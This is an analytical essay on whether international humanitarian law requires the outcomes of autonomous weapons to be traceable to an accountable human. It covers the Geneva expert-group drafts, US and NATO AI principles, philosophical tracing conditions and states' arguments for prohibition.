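# Must the outcomes of autonomous weapons be traceable to human agency? Traceability, accountability and the case for prohibition under international humanitarian law

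## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the Geneva talks

Some states hold that whatever an autonomous weapon does in war must be traceable to a human who can be held accountable for it, and that weapons that fail this test should be prohibited or restricted. The United States denies that the law of war requires such traceability, and argues that the existing duties of states, commanders and soldiers ensure accountability without it. They disagree partly because speakers use "traceable" to mean different things.

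International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. It binds both sides, whoever started the fighting. Its main sources are the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols of 1977 and the customary practice of states. None of those treaties mentions autonomous weapons, so the argument is about whether rules written for people who aim their own weapons already establish who is responsible when a machine selects the target.

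### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. In the UN talks in Geneva, diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has spent years on the exact wording. The group's chair kept a running draft, the "rolling text", from 2024 to 2026. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version dated 18 December 2025, defines a LAWS as at least one weapon "functionally integrated" with other technology, where the whole can identify a target, select it and engage it with no operator intervening in those steps. A system still counts if an operator set the parameters of the target beforehand, or if a particular use of it kills nobody. The text leaves room to exclude certain types of system later.

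The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy mounts on ships, fits this description. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles faster than any human gunner could. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States said that armed forces had used the Phalanx and the larger Aegis system for decades without controversy.

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is an offensive example. It is a loitering munition, a flying warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. The crew launches it towards a region where they expect enemy air defences, and it searches for radar emissions and dives onto the source. The crew chooses the kind of target and the area but may not know about the particular radar that the Harpy destroys. A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition as long as a pilot picks each target.

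Neither the Phalanx nor the Harpy depends on modern artificial intelligence. The United States opposes any definition based on how sophisticated the software is. It argues that the relevant legal issues are how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do. Its own military definition also covers systems that an operator supervises and can override, if they can select and engage targets without further input.

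If the definition is too broad, even an old landmine qualifies, as Breaking Defense (2023) observed, since it explodes under a footstep with no human decision at that moment. Delegations were still working on this problem in the last week of the talks, when they debated an exception for systems whose users determine the specific target themselves, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the meeting of 1 September 2026. Norway took the exception to cover one individual target, such as a vehicle with a known licence plate, or one group in a single place, such as a convoy on a road, but not three known enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield. Israel thought the essential question was who determines the target, regardless of when the strike occurs. China objected to making the moment of engagement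 a condition, because nobody can fix that moment in advance for weapons that the victim sets off, and many non-autonomous weapons would then count as LAWS.

Three days later the group adopted a new formula by consensus. It covers weapons and components "operating together" if the combination is "capable of" identifying, selecting and lethally engaging a target without a human operator's intervention. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari doubts the chair's assurance that the new wording means the same as the old. In a networked force, one sensor may find a target, a second system may validate it and a third may fire, and the parts can change from one strike to the next. Sari argues that it may therefore be impossible to say in advance which combination makes up the weapon. This matters for traceability because the people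 in charge of each part may belong to different units.

### Three rules for attacks, and two ways to break the law

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which are not aimed at a specific military objective or use a weapon that cannot be aimed at one. Airports also have radars, so a crew launching a Harpy needs good grounds to believe that the radars the weapon might strike in the search area are military.

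*Proportionality* forbids an attack when the attacker expects incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test applies to expectations at the time of the decision, so the outcome alone can neither prove a breach nor excuse a reckless order. A commander using an autonomous weapon has to make this estimate before knowing exactly what the weapon will strike, or when. The longer the weapon searches and the wider the area, the more possibilities the estimate has to cover.

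*Precautions in attack* are the steps that planners and commanders must take where feasible: verifying the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected civilian harm is excessive. For autonomous weapons, the United States lists measures such as changing where and when a system operates, warning civilians, and monitoring the system while it runs. Calling off an attack requires some means of stopping the weapon, so the December 2025 text calls for systems that people can deactivate in time, or that destroy or neutralize themselves.

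All three principles bind people and the states or armed groups they fight for. The delegations wrote in the rolling text that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The United States concludes from this that a weapon need not be able to judge proportionality, or make any other legal determination, as long as the person using it complies with the law. Many advocates of new rules start from the same premise but worry that someone who cannot foresee what a system will do may be unable to make the judgement the law demands.

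IHL also distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. A weapon is unlawful in itself, however carefully soldiers use it, if by its nature it causes needless injury or suffering, or if it is inherently indiscriminate. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who fires it at a civilian uses it unlawfully. The Phalanx is likewise lawful on a warship in open water, but a captain who left it in automatic mode beside a busy civilian air route might well breach the duty of precaution.

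Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States never ratified that protocol, but it reviews the legality of its weapons under its own military policy. The distinction between "some" and "all" circumstances complicates a traceability rule, because untraceability could be a defect of the machine, present in every use, or it could come from the way a particular force deployed an ordinary one.

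### The forum and its consensus rule

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to deal with weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention contains general provisions, and its five annexed protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. It has 128 parties. In his 2025 briefing as chair of the GGE, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, Robert in den Bosch stressed that they include all the major military powers, which some other weapons treaties cannot match.

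The parties set up the GGE in 2016, and it began work the following year. Any party may take part, and states outside the treaty, the International Committee of the Red Cross and campaign groups attend as observers. The group adopts its reports by consensus, which in practice lets one state block a proposal that a hundred others support. In November 2026, opposition from powers including the United States and Russia kept the convention's review conference from opening treaty negotiations, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

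The consensus rule also helps show what states agree on, because anything the group adopts has been accepted, or at least not blocked, by the United States, Russia and China. But the wording has to be loose enough for each of them to tolerate.

The eleven guiding principles of 2019 show both effects. The group had affirmed ten of them a year earlier, in the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), and later added one on human-machine interaction. The parties endorsed the full set in the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019). Under principle (b), human "responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained" because accountability cannot pass to machines. The principle covers a weapon's entire life cycle. Principle (d) calls for accountability in accordance with applicable international law, including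 through "a responsible chain of human command and control". Under principle (i), policy measures should not anthropomorphize the technology.

These principles are not binding, and the group affirmed them without prejudice to later discussions. Both sides of the traceability dispute can accept them. A state that wants tracing can read principle (b), which says human responsibility must be retained, as a demand that no one should field a system that breaks the link between a decision and its outcome. The United States can read the same principle as a description of existing law, since machines cannot bear responsibility and the people who use them already do. Principle (i) suits the American reading somewhat better because it discourages talk of machines that "decide", but it does not settle who is responsible for a given strike.

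In November 2023 the parties gave the group its first three-year mandate. The group was to draw up, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to report to the review conference at the end of 2026. This wording let the group draft without settling an old disagreement over what kind of instrument, if any, was needed. The 2018 report had listed the options that delegations put forward: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further work on how existing obligations apply, and no new legal measures, since some held that IHL covers these weapons fully.

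In den Bosch called the rolling text his "best guess" at what a set of elements could look like. He and his team revised it after the formal sessions and arranged it in five parts: characterization of LAWS, application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, further measures such as legal review and testing, and responsibility and accountability. The December 2025 version included the standard diplomatic caveat that there was no consensus on any part until there was consensus on the whole.

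### Prohibit some systems, regulate the rest

Most proposals in the talks follow what delegates call the two-tier approach, which prohibits certain autonomous weapons and allows the rest but regulates how states develop and use them. The United States accepts this structure, which it traces to the older distinction between weapons that are unlawful by nature and unlawful uses of lawful weapons. The CCW's protocols contain precedents for both tiers. The protocol on blinding lasers bans a class of weapon, while the protocol on incendiary weapons restricts their use near civilians without banning them.

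In the December 2025 text, the first tier covers LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, that are of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, or that for any other reason cannot be used in compliance with IHL. The text also prohibits using LAWS in an attack if the user cannot anticipate and limit their effects as IHL requires in the circumstances. This prohibition depends on the situation as much as on the weapon, so the same loitering munition might meet the requirement over an empty desert but not over a town.

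The second tier rests on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should keep the systems under a responsible chain of command, limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements, and prevent the systems from significantly changing their own mission parameters without human intervention. Even the chair, In den Bosch, was unsure how much human involvement this requires, asking whether an operator who takes the device out of its box has intervened and answering, "Probably not".

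The choice of tier affects how much force a rule has. The first tier uses the language of prohibition, whereas the second lists control measures that states "should" take. Human Rights Watch objected to this difference in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), saying that the draft contained positive obligations on human control but did not make clear that a system without such control warrants a prohibition.

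A traceability rule could also go in either tier. In the first, it would outlaw any system whose outcomes nobody could trace to a responsible person, however accurate the system was. In the second, the weapon would stay lawful, but its users would have to keep records, name the responsible commander or limit it to missions in which its outcomes could be traced to a human decision. The December 2025 text contains no such rule in either tier, although earlier drafts referred to a "traceable" chain of human command. The draft articles that the United States and six allies have submitted to the GGE contain something close to a first-tier rule. They prohibit designing autonomous weapons to carry out attacks that "would not be the responsibility of the commanders and operators" who use them.

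## What "traceable" can mean

A rule against untraceable weapons would have to specify what investigators must be able to trace and where the trace must end. Diplomats, engineers and philosophers use "traceable" for at least three properties, and a weapon can have one without the others.

### A person, a record or a cause

An outcome is *traceable to human agency* if one can trace it to a decision by an identifiable person who can answer for it. This excludes someone who merely stood next to the machine, because that person made no decision. It also excludes "the army" and "the manufacturer", because neither is an identifiable person. A person can answer for a decision only if they had the authority to make it and knew, or were in a position to know, enough about the weapon to be held to account fairly.

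Suppose a Harpy destroys the radar of a civilian airport. The outcome is traceable to human agency if a battery commander chose the search area and the launch time, knowing that the weapon dives onto any radar whose emissions match its settings. Tracing the outcome to the commander does not settle whether she broke the law, because she may have had good grounds to believe that every radar in the area was military.

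The definition leaves open whether it is enough that such a person exists, or whether investigators must also be able to prove who it was. It makes sense to keep the two questions separate, because a commander who gave an order is still the person who gave it even if a fire destroys all the records. If the definition required proof, losing the records could mean that no one counted as having made the decision.

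A system has *technical traceability* if people can later reconstruct its data, design and operation from records. For a weapon with a machine-learning target recognizer, the records might include the training images, the software version on board, the sensor data and the recognizer's confidence score when the weapon fired. They may also name the engineer who approved the software or the officer who launched the weapon, but technical traceability doesn't require this.

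*Causal traceability* means that investigators can establish which physical event produced an effect. If both sides fired missiles over a town and a building collapsed, fragments, the shape of the crater and radar tracks may show whose missile fell there and whether an interceptor had knocked it off course. Investigators did this kind of work long before weapons contained computers.

The law attaches different consequences to these findings. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) notes that some forms of civil liability require only fairly simple causal control over events. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Evidence of what caused an explosion might therefore support a claim for compensation but fall well short of what a war crimes court needs.

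Drafters can keep these senses separate, as the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) illustrates. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill in June 2026, and it is not law. One clause would make the Pentagon identify a commander as accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much artificial intelligence (AI) contributed to it. A separate clause would require records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, in enough detail for a later review. These records would also have to cover the accountable commander, which would connect the machine's history to a person. Another clause would require technologies and data sources that cleared personnel can audit and, as far as possible, explain.

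### The United Kingdom's objection to the word

The Geneva drafts distinguished these senses less clearly. Earlier versions of the rolling text applied "traceable" to the chain of human command. By the GGE's last week of talks, in early September 2026, the word had moved to a subparagraph about the weapons themselves, alongside "predictable" and "explainable".

The United Kingdom was concerned about this use of the word, according to another machine-made transcript from the United Nations (2026). Its delegate said that none of the three terms has a distinct legal meaning, but that all are common technical terms in national and multilateral statements on responsible use. In that context, she argued, "traceable" generally refers to the ability to track and reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, its data lineage (where its data came from and how developers altered them) and the decision logic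 behind its outputs, rather than to following a weapon back to an accountable decision maker. Since this technical meaning is close to explainability, the United Kingdom suggested that referring only to explainability would make the text clearer. It did not object to keeping traceability as long as the text tied it to explainability.

Other delegations wanted to keep the word. Mexico thought predictability, explainability and traceability together provide a basis for meaningful human control and accountability. Peru asked for a reference to the traceability and explainability of the systems' effects, and Spain regarded all three properties as cornerstones of compliance with humanitarian law. None of the three states defined "traceable" in these interventions. Mexico's reference to accountability suggests that it hoped for more than good technical records, but a state could also value such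 records because they help investigators find the person responsible.

Australia acknowledged that terms with separate technical meanings are difficult to use. It was more concerned with whether a system is predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement, and it supported a qualifier such as "adequately".

The American and NATO principles largely support the British account of technical usage. It is less clear that "explainable" could replace "traceable", even in the technical sense. Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a system produced a given output. Engineers may have a complete log of a neural network's inputs and outputs and still be unable to say why it classified one vehicle as a tank and another as a tractor. Conversely, the Harpy's basic behaviour is easy to explain, but it destroys itself in the attack, along with any record stored on board.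 A text that required only explainability could therefore leave investigators without evidence of what a weapon did in a particular attack, even if everyone understood how it generally works.

Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, speaking jointly as observers, also treated traceability and explainability as distinct. They found explainability in several other paragraphs of the draft but thought traceability was perhaps its least covered concept. They would have dropped the label and, in the paragraph on investigations, added a sentence about keeping operational logs.

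### "Traceable" in the American and NATO principles

The United States denies that the law of war requires traceability to human agency, yet "traceable" is one of its principles for military AI. The two positions are compatible because the principle is mainly technical and is a matter of policy rather than an interpretation of humanitarian law.

The Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "traceable" principle commits the department to developing and deploying AI so that relevant staff have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how developers build it and how units operate it. The department specified in a May 2021 memorandum reaffirming the principles that this includes "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

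This wording requires people to be able to reconstruct past events and also to understand the technology while they develop and use it. But it does not require anyone to answer for a particular outcome. Human responsibility is covered by a separate principle, "responsible", under which personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI.

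The drafting history makes the division between "responsible" and "traceable" clearer. The department based its principles on recommendations from an advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board. The board's draft, in the *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, made human beings responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems. The adopted version omits "outcomes". That omission may not mean much, since a person responsible for using a weapon will often be responsible for what it does. Still, the board had placed outcomes under "responsible", and its version of "traceable" concerned what technical experts understand and document.

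The 2020 principles remain in place, though their practical weight is uncertain. In the Pentagon's January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined "Responsible AI" to emphasize objective models and freedom from suppliers' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. He also ordered officials to align all existing AI guidance with the strategy and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy does not mention or repeal the principles. Because they rest on memoranda rather than statute, the board could presumably waive requirements that derive from the principles.

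Nine months later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still treated the principles as current. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes Responsible AI as the department's approach to implementing them and lists the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer as the person in charge. GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects about six "tenets" that the department adopted in 2021 to put the principles into practice. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that officials from four of the projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey did not single out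 traceability, so it cannot show how many systems would fail that principle. Schiff's bill would give the principles, as they stood on 1 January 2025, statutory force for AI-enabled weapons, so that later policy changes could not weaken the obligation.

NATO's principle of "Explainability and Traceability" dates from the alliance's first AI strategy, in 2021. Under the principle, NATO and its members commit to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methodologies, sources and procedures. They also commit to verification, assessment and validation by NATO or its members. The principle uses traceability in the technical sense and treats it together with explainability, which fits the British view that the two are closely related. It does not mention logs or specify how much understanding is "appropriate". As in the American list, accountability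 has its own principle, under which "clear human responsibility shall apply".

NATO's defence ministers had agreed these principles for all types of AI, and NATO confirmed in its plan for autonomy that they apply to AI-enabled autonomous systems. In its revised 2024 AI strategy, NATO kept all six principles and called for testing against them. In its digital strategy of January 2026, NATO (2026) promises to accelerate AI in its digital services "with consideration for" the principles. That phrase is weaker than the 2021 commitment, but NATO does not withdraw the earlier document. In the 2026 strategy, NATO uses "traceability" in yet another sense, for design documents that engineers can link to the mission a system serves.

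The British delegate was therefore right that major military policies use "traceable" as a technical term. That usage does not settle what the word should mean in an instrument on weapons, because delegations can define it differently. But if a treaty used the word without defining it, the United States and its allies could easily read it as they do in their own policies.

### The tracing condition in philosophy

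Philosophers of responsibility trace an outcome to a person. "Meaningful human control" is the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. Campaigners and diplomats had adopted the phrase without a detailed theory of what it meant. To clarify it, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and their own version of tracing.

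Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The paper's example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that recognized enemy vehicles by a similarly accidental feature would fail the tracking condition even if it had hit the right targets so far.

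The tracing condition requires an autonomous system to be designed so that people can "always trace back the outcome of its operations to at least one human" in the chain of design and operation. It is adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action only if the mechanism that produced it is their own, in the sense that they have taken responsibility for it. To take responsibility, they must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them morally for those effects, and they must base both beliefs on appropriate evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets these requirements, because they know they are relying on chance and so cannot blame the coin for the result.

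Responsibility for a harmful act may lie in an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be too impaired to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we still blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, we would trace the crash to that person instead.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's earlier and later acts to systems with many people and machines. Their example is a pilot who relies on an automatic collision avoidance system. The pilot should check beforehand, or have others check, that the aircraft will allow him to do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked and did not, his responsibility for a collision traces back to that omission. If he did all he reasonably could, responsibility may trace back to a designer, an inspector or a mechanic. The designers also have a duty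 to build the system so that users can make such checks.

Later papers state more explicitly what the person to whom an outcome is traced must understand. According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), a system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects must be traceable to the "proper moral and technical understanding" of at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it. That person need only be in a position to have this understanding. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) adds acceptance, summarizing the idea behind the condition as requiring agents to understand and accept the mechanisms by which they make moral decisions. For the Harpy, someone would have to understand that it may strike any matching radar in the area, including civilian ones, and recognize that others may justly hold them to account for this. Signing a form accepting responsibility would not be enough if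 the person who signed it had no idea what the weapon could do.

One objection is that the developers and users of a learning system may have no warning of a particular failure, so tracing the outcome to their earlier choices looks like blaming them for bad luck. The drunk driver, by contrast, is to blame because everyone knows what drunk driving can lead to. A defender can reply that the condition concerns possible effects and not every detail, so a commander who launches a system knowing that it is unpredictable resembles the person who tosses the coin. But this comparison fails if the commander doesn't know how unpredictable the system is, for example because careful testing gave her good reason to trust it.

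Knowledge may also be divided between engineers who understand the software and a commander who knows the town where a unit will use it. If one person must have full moral and technical understanding, few modern weapons of any kind would pass, since even a pilot relies on people he has never met. A more modest requirement would be easier to meet, but meeting it would show less about control. Because the test uses the word "proper", whoever applies it must decide how much understanding to require.

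For lawyers, the most serious difficulty may be that a designer who understood the weapon years before the war could satisfy the condition, even though humanitarian law places the duties to verify targets and assess proportionality on those who plan, decide on and carry out the attack. A designer's understanding cannot replace the commander's estimate of civilian harm on a given day. To turn the condition into a legal rule, a state would probably have to require that someone in the chain of command understand the weapon, which is stricter than what the philosophers proposed.

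A weapons reviewer also cannot tell from inspecting the machine whether its operator will have the necessary understanding, because that depends on training, briefings and the time available. Placing an operator in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, does not guarantee that understanding either. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that many consider this requirement too loose because operators often have incomplete information, little time, and a tendency to accept what an automated system proposes. The tracing condition usefully excludes an operator who is there only to take the blame, but it does not supply the practical test of understanding that a reviewer would need.

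These objections count against treating the tracing condition as a ready-made legal standard, though they do not refute the idea that someone should understand a weapon before a force uses it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a 2025 paper that works within the same framework, acknowledges that in law the broader concept of meaningful human control is still fairly vague and that scholars continue to dispute it.

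### Predictability, reliability, explainability and control

Traceability is distinct from predictability and the other desirable properties that delegations often list with it. Predictability concerns what people can anticipate before they use a weapon, and traceability concerns what they can establish afterwards. An unguided bomb can be fairly predictable yet leave no electronic record, while an experimental drone that records its every movement can still behave in ways its makers did not expect.

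Reliability means that a system consistently performs as intended. A loitering munition that almost always finds and hits a military radar is reliable, but its crew may be unable to predict which radar it will hit. Conversely, a commander can partly predict the results of an unreliable weapon if tests show that one in ten fails to explode.

Control is people's ability to limit what a system does or to stop it. The crew of a Phalanx can switch it off whether or not it keeps logs, and good records don't give anyone control over a weapon in flight. If the operators of a long-range munition lose contact with it, they can no longer intervene, but the decision to launch it is still theirs.

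These properties also differ in how closely they relate to existing law. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute argued that the rules on precautions and proportionality depend on predictability, even though no treaty lists it as a separate requirement, because both rules presume that people can foresee an attack's effects. Ukraine defended predictability and reliability as common sense, since any responsible commander would want them. Neither argument extends directly to technical traceability, because a record made during an attack comes too late to inform the decision to launch it. Such records can still help commanders plan the next attack, and they matter to investigators.

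Traceability to human agency depends more on predictability than technical traceability does. A person who could not anticipate a weapon's effects even in general terms may be unable to answer for them, except by admitting that it was reckless to use the weapon at all. A log of the attack would be just as complete whether or not the person could anticipate those effects.

### Four cases

If an autonomous munition strikes a civilian bus, how far anyone can trace the strike depends on whether full logs exist and whether a person can answer for it.

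*Full logs and an answerable person.* Suppose a commander picks a stretch of road and launches the munition, knowing from tests that it sometimes mistakes buses for troop carriers. The logs contain the sensor images, the software version and the order. The strike is traceable in all three senses. Investigators can check whether the weapon behaved as it had in tests, and a court can consider whether the commander's decision was reasonable.

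A strike can be fully logged without anyone being answerable for it. Suppose one unit's drone classifies a civilian bus as military, a second unit's software confirms the classification, and a third unit's launcher fires automatically under preset settings. Each officer understands one part of the system and reasonably expects another stage to filter out civilian vehicles. Engineers can replay every step, so the strike is technically traceable, but nobody made a decision with an adequate understanding of what the combined system could do. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

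This case is probably rarer than it seems. Somebody ordered the three systems to be connected, and if that person failed to ask how they would work together, the strike may be traceable to that failure, as with the pilot who skipped his checks. There is a true gap only if everyone made reasonable checks and still did not understand how the combined system would work.

*An answerable person without logs.* The commander has the same knowledge and gives the same order as in the case with full logs, but the munition records nothing and the explosion destroys it. Witnesses and radio messages may still show who ordered the attack. She is in much the same position as an artillery officer who fires an unguided shell, so she remains responsible for the launch. But without logs, it is harder to tell a mistake she could have foreseen from a malfunction or enemy jamming. This could protect a reckless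 commander or leave a careful one unable to show that she took care.

A strike may be traceable neither to a responsible person nor through the system's history. In this case, several contractors have altered the target recognizer in small steps, each harmless on its own as far as anyone could tell. The unit relied in good faith on a test certificate, and nobody kept records of the changes or the flight. Fragments with a serial number might still show whose weapon hit the bus, which could be enough to identify the state whose forces launched it.

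Which of the two middle cases a prohibition on untraceable weapons would ban depends on the meaning of "traceable". Under the technical meaning that the United Kingdom described, it would ban the commander's munition, which has no logs, but allow the network with full logs. If "traceable" means traceable to human agency, the prohibition would ban the network instead. A strict requirement for technical records would also outlaw much older weapons, such as unguided artillery shells, which leave no logs, unless its drafters confined it to autonomous weapons.

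## The case that outcomes must trace back to human agency

Governments have usually made this case in a sentence or two within a longer call for human control over weapons. Many of these statements appear in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report for which the Secretary-General asked all member states for their views. Together, these statements form an argument that the law relies on people who can answer for what they do, and that certain weapons should therefore be banned.

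### Who asks for a trace to a person

Costa Rica came close to demanding outright that outcomes be traceable to human agency. It feared that unclear responsibility for autonomous weapons would let people break international law with impunity, so it called for mechanisms to make the systems' decisions and actions "traceable and attributable to human decision makers". The word "attributable" means that technical traceability alone would not be enough. Costa Rica also argued that weapons that do not preserve human agency over the use of force cannot comply with international law.

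Canada opposed fully autonomous weapons partly because, it wrote, removing humans from part of the weapons' life cycle would make responsibility for decisions "difficult to trace". Unlike Costa Rica, Canada was not pressing for a treaty, and it thought it unclear which gaps in the present framework a new instrument would fill.

Other states ask for much the same thing. Cuba wants to prohibit all systems that "prevent the attribution of responsibility" when someone breaches a binding obligation. Guatemala argued that a lethal system outside human control would make it impossible to assign responsibility, because a machine cannot be criminally responsible. Ireland called for "a clear and unambiguous line of human responsibility and accountability" between people's reasons for deploying a weapon and the direct consequences of its use.

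The phrase "human agency" had come up in the GGE some years before, in the chair's summary of the group's September 2020 meeting. The chair, Ljupcho Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, wrote that the use of force "must reflect human agency and human intention" and that humans must make the judgements required to authorize it, as quoted in a Human Rights Watch review. This wording concerns what people intend when they authorize force. A rule on tracing would also have to cover outcomes that nobody intended, such as a strike on a civilian bus. The summary was Gjorgjinski's own account of the discussion and of 30 written submissions, so it committed no state to anything. Russia, which had stayed away, insisted that the meeting had no official status.

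### Support for "traceable" systems

The word "traceable", which Peru, Mexico and Spain defended in September 2026, described a property of the weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, Peru addressed human responsibility only when it discussed later paragraphs of the draft. There it supported the statement that accountability cannot pass to machines, and it particularly stressed keeping the systems within a responsible chain of command and control.

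Ireland wants both human responsibility and traceability but treats them separately. It asked for a line of human responsibility on ethical grounds and, under the heading of bias, recommended documenting the data sets used in autonomous weapons to enhance "traceability". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, draws a similar distinction. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) ties accountability to meaningful human control, while another of its comments on the draft lists traceability among the properties that help people understand a system's effects.

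The day before the talks ended, the chair circulated a revised draft that kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable", the reverse of what the United Kingdom had suggested. Peru welcomed the traceability requirement as one of the draft's major achievements, while Chile regretted the loss of explainability, according to another United Nations transcript. Nottingham University, an observer, proposed defining traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour. A separate paragraph of the draft covered the responsible chain of human command and control. A state's support for "traceable" in the 2026 text is therefore weak evidence that it wants to trace outcomes to a person.

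### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the case for prohibition runs as follows:

1. The law of war presupposes that a person is answerable for each use of force.
2. Investigators and courts can find that person only if the outcome traces back to a human decision.
3. Some autonomous weapons break the trace.
4. States should prohibit any weapon that breaks it.

Supporters say existing law requires that a person be answerable. They mostly propose the prohibition as new law, although Guatemala thinks that weapons outside human control already violate the Geneva Conventions, and Canada believes that weapons without a degree of human control and accountability would not comply with humanitarian law. The premises linking the requirement to the prohibition are claims about how people establish responsibility and how machines behave. Some states also defend both the need for a human agent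 and the ban on ethical grounds.

Guatemala argues that a person must be answerable because the Geneva Conventions' sections on punishing war crimes, as it reads them, require individual criminal responsibility. That supports a duty to find whoever is answerable for a crime, but not for every use of force, since many attacks in war are lawful.

The rules on attack provide a broader basis for requiring traceability. Proportionality depends on what an attacker expects, so some person must form that expectation. If a weapon strikes in circumstances that no person considered even in general terms, nobody has made the assessment that the law requires. The United Kingdom has doubts about the word "traceable", but it described the law in similar terms in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate spoke of a legal agent to whom the law is addressed, who judges an attack's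 expected effects and applies those judgements through measures of control. The United States agrees that people must comply with the rules on attack but denies that this requires tracing outcomes to human agency.

At the same session, Panama argued that states must keep the concept of human control, partly because they need it to determine who would be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon's operation led to a violation of humanitarian law or a war crime. Stop Killer Robots had told the group in March that responsibility and accountability "can only be possible" with meaningful human control. Criminal law gives them some support, because courts judge people by what they chose to do and what they knew at the time. If no human decision led to a strike, a court could pick a defendant only by rank or by who happened to be nearby, and that person would be a scapegoat.

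Control is a stricter condition than tracing, however, because a strike can still be traced to the crew's decision to launch even if they lose contact with the munition afterward. Austria's version of the claim is closer to tracing. It holds that accountability requires the people who authorize force to be able to explain and predict its foreseeable effects. A crew could meet this condition at launch even if they lost contact with the munition a minute later.

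Delegations also disagreed about how close to the strike the human decision must be. The draft before them in September allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly. Nigeria did not want this to permit nominal involvement, and Bangladesh warned against involvement that is merely remote or procedural. Israel objected to wording that might require a human determination for each use, because people can also exercise judgement in advance, when they design a system, set its operating limits and plan the mission. If such advance decisions are enough, almost any strike can be traced to somebody and a traceability rule would exclude very little. Otherwise, whoever applies the rule must decide how much involvement is enough.

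States differ in how confidently they claim that some autonomous weapons prevent outcomes from being traced to human agency. Cuba holds that the nature of these weapons makes it "difficult or impossible" to attribute an unlawful act to a state or an individual. Canada predicts only difficulty, and Costa Rica says that the lack of clarity could weaken attribution. Fiji says operators might be hard to hold responsible for what a weapon does because they have no direct control over when, where and against whom it applies force. All four governments argue from how the weapons work, and none cites an actual strike that nobody could trace.

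Fiji's explanation is too broad to establish a break on its own. A soldier who lays a landmine does not know when it will explode or who will step on it, but investigators can still ask who laid it and on whose orders. The claim is more convincing for a system that can change its own task. Germany and Finland want to outlaw systems that can set their own objectives or modify their mission without human validation. Suppose a commander sends such a weapon to destroy radars, and in flight it reclassifies fuel trucks as a better target and hits a row of civilian tankers. Nobody decided to attack trucks, and the commander may have had no reason to expect it. But if she knew that the weapon could switch targets, the strike would trace to her choice to use it anyway.

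This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it covers fewer weapons. The Patriot air defence system can fire without human intervention once a crew has activated it, but Germany does not count it as autonomous because its algorithms are deterministic and do not calculate probabilities. The outcomes of a Harpy, which attacks only the kind of target its crew selected, would presumably also be traceable to human agency.

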